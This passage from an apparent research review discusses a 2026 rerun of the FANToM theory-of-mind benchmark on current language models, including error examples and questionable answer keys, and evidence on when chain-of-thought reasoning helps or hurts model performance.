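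In 2026, Lukas Frei reran FANToM on current models, using 174 of its 870 sets of questions. The best strict score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3%. In the rerun, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%, with GPT-5.5 highest at 67.4%. People scored 87.5% in the original study. With 174 sets, the margin of error is about seven points, so the gap is probably not chance. The comparison isn't exact, though, because a language model graded the new answers, while the original study used simpler automatic methods.

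The models did better when they chose between two statements of a belief than when they had to list everyone who knew something. Some answers failed to account for who was present. In one conversation, Nathaniel arrives after Josue describes volunteering in Ecuador, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard him. Other answers were too cautious and left out people who had clearly heard a remark but never acknowledged it.

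A few items also have doubtful answer keys. In one, Collin tells Elena about a family tradition. Elena leaves, Nina arrives, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he thinks she does, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena.

Newer models did better in the rerun, but they differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides longer reasoning, so the rerun doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to reasoning. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), which tests whether models can act to give someone a particular belief, also found progress. Older models succeeded less often when the goal involved a second-order false belief, but first- and second-order goals seemed equally difficult for newer models.

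### Whether deliberation spoils intuitive judgments

Gong and colleagues suggest that long reasoning about minds often replaces a correct first intuition. People also sometimes do worse when they put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) proposed using such cases to predict where chain-of-thought will hurt models, and tested six of them.

Chain-of-thought clearly hurt performance on three tasks. When models had to judge whether a string of letters followed the same hidden pattern as 15 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4%. All six models tested on recognising faces also got worse. In the third task, models learned labels for ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle had a unique licence plate. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list with a direct prompt and 12.5 with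 chain-of-thought, probably because it kept returning to the 80% rule in its reasoning.

Results on the other three tasks were mixed. On one set of questions about logical contradictions, chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9%. Liu and colleagues explain that the models have more knowledge of logic than the people in the original experiment and don't share people's memory limits.

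None of the six tasks involves beliefs, and the proposal is a poor fit for tasks about deeply nested beliefs. People did better on such tasks when Wilson and colleagues encouraged them to work slowly and carefully, so models can't be sharing a human tendency to do worse after careful thought. Chain-of-thought also helped frontier models on HopToM.

The evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning helps models understand implied meaning, which people usually grasp at once. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped on questions about social intent by giving the model a chance to reconsider a literal reading. But in the English stories that Cao and colleagues used, chain-of-thought slightly raised the share of errors that were literal readings.

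The vehicle task is the closest match to the findings on belief. In most false-belief tests, a person who was away or saw a misleading label is mistaken, and a model that reasons its way to this rule may overlook a detail that means the rule doesn't apply. This could explain Claude's mistake about the object in plain view and o3-mini's growing trouble with true beliefs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because chain-of-thought helped most with the stories about a known liar, where the usual rule doesn't work either.
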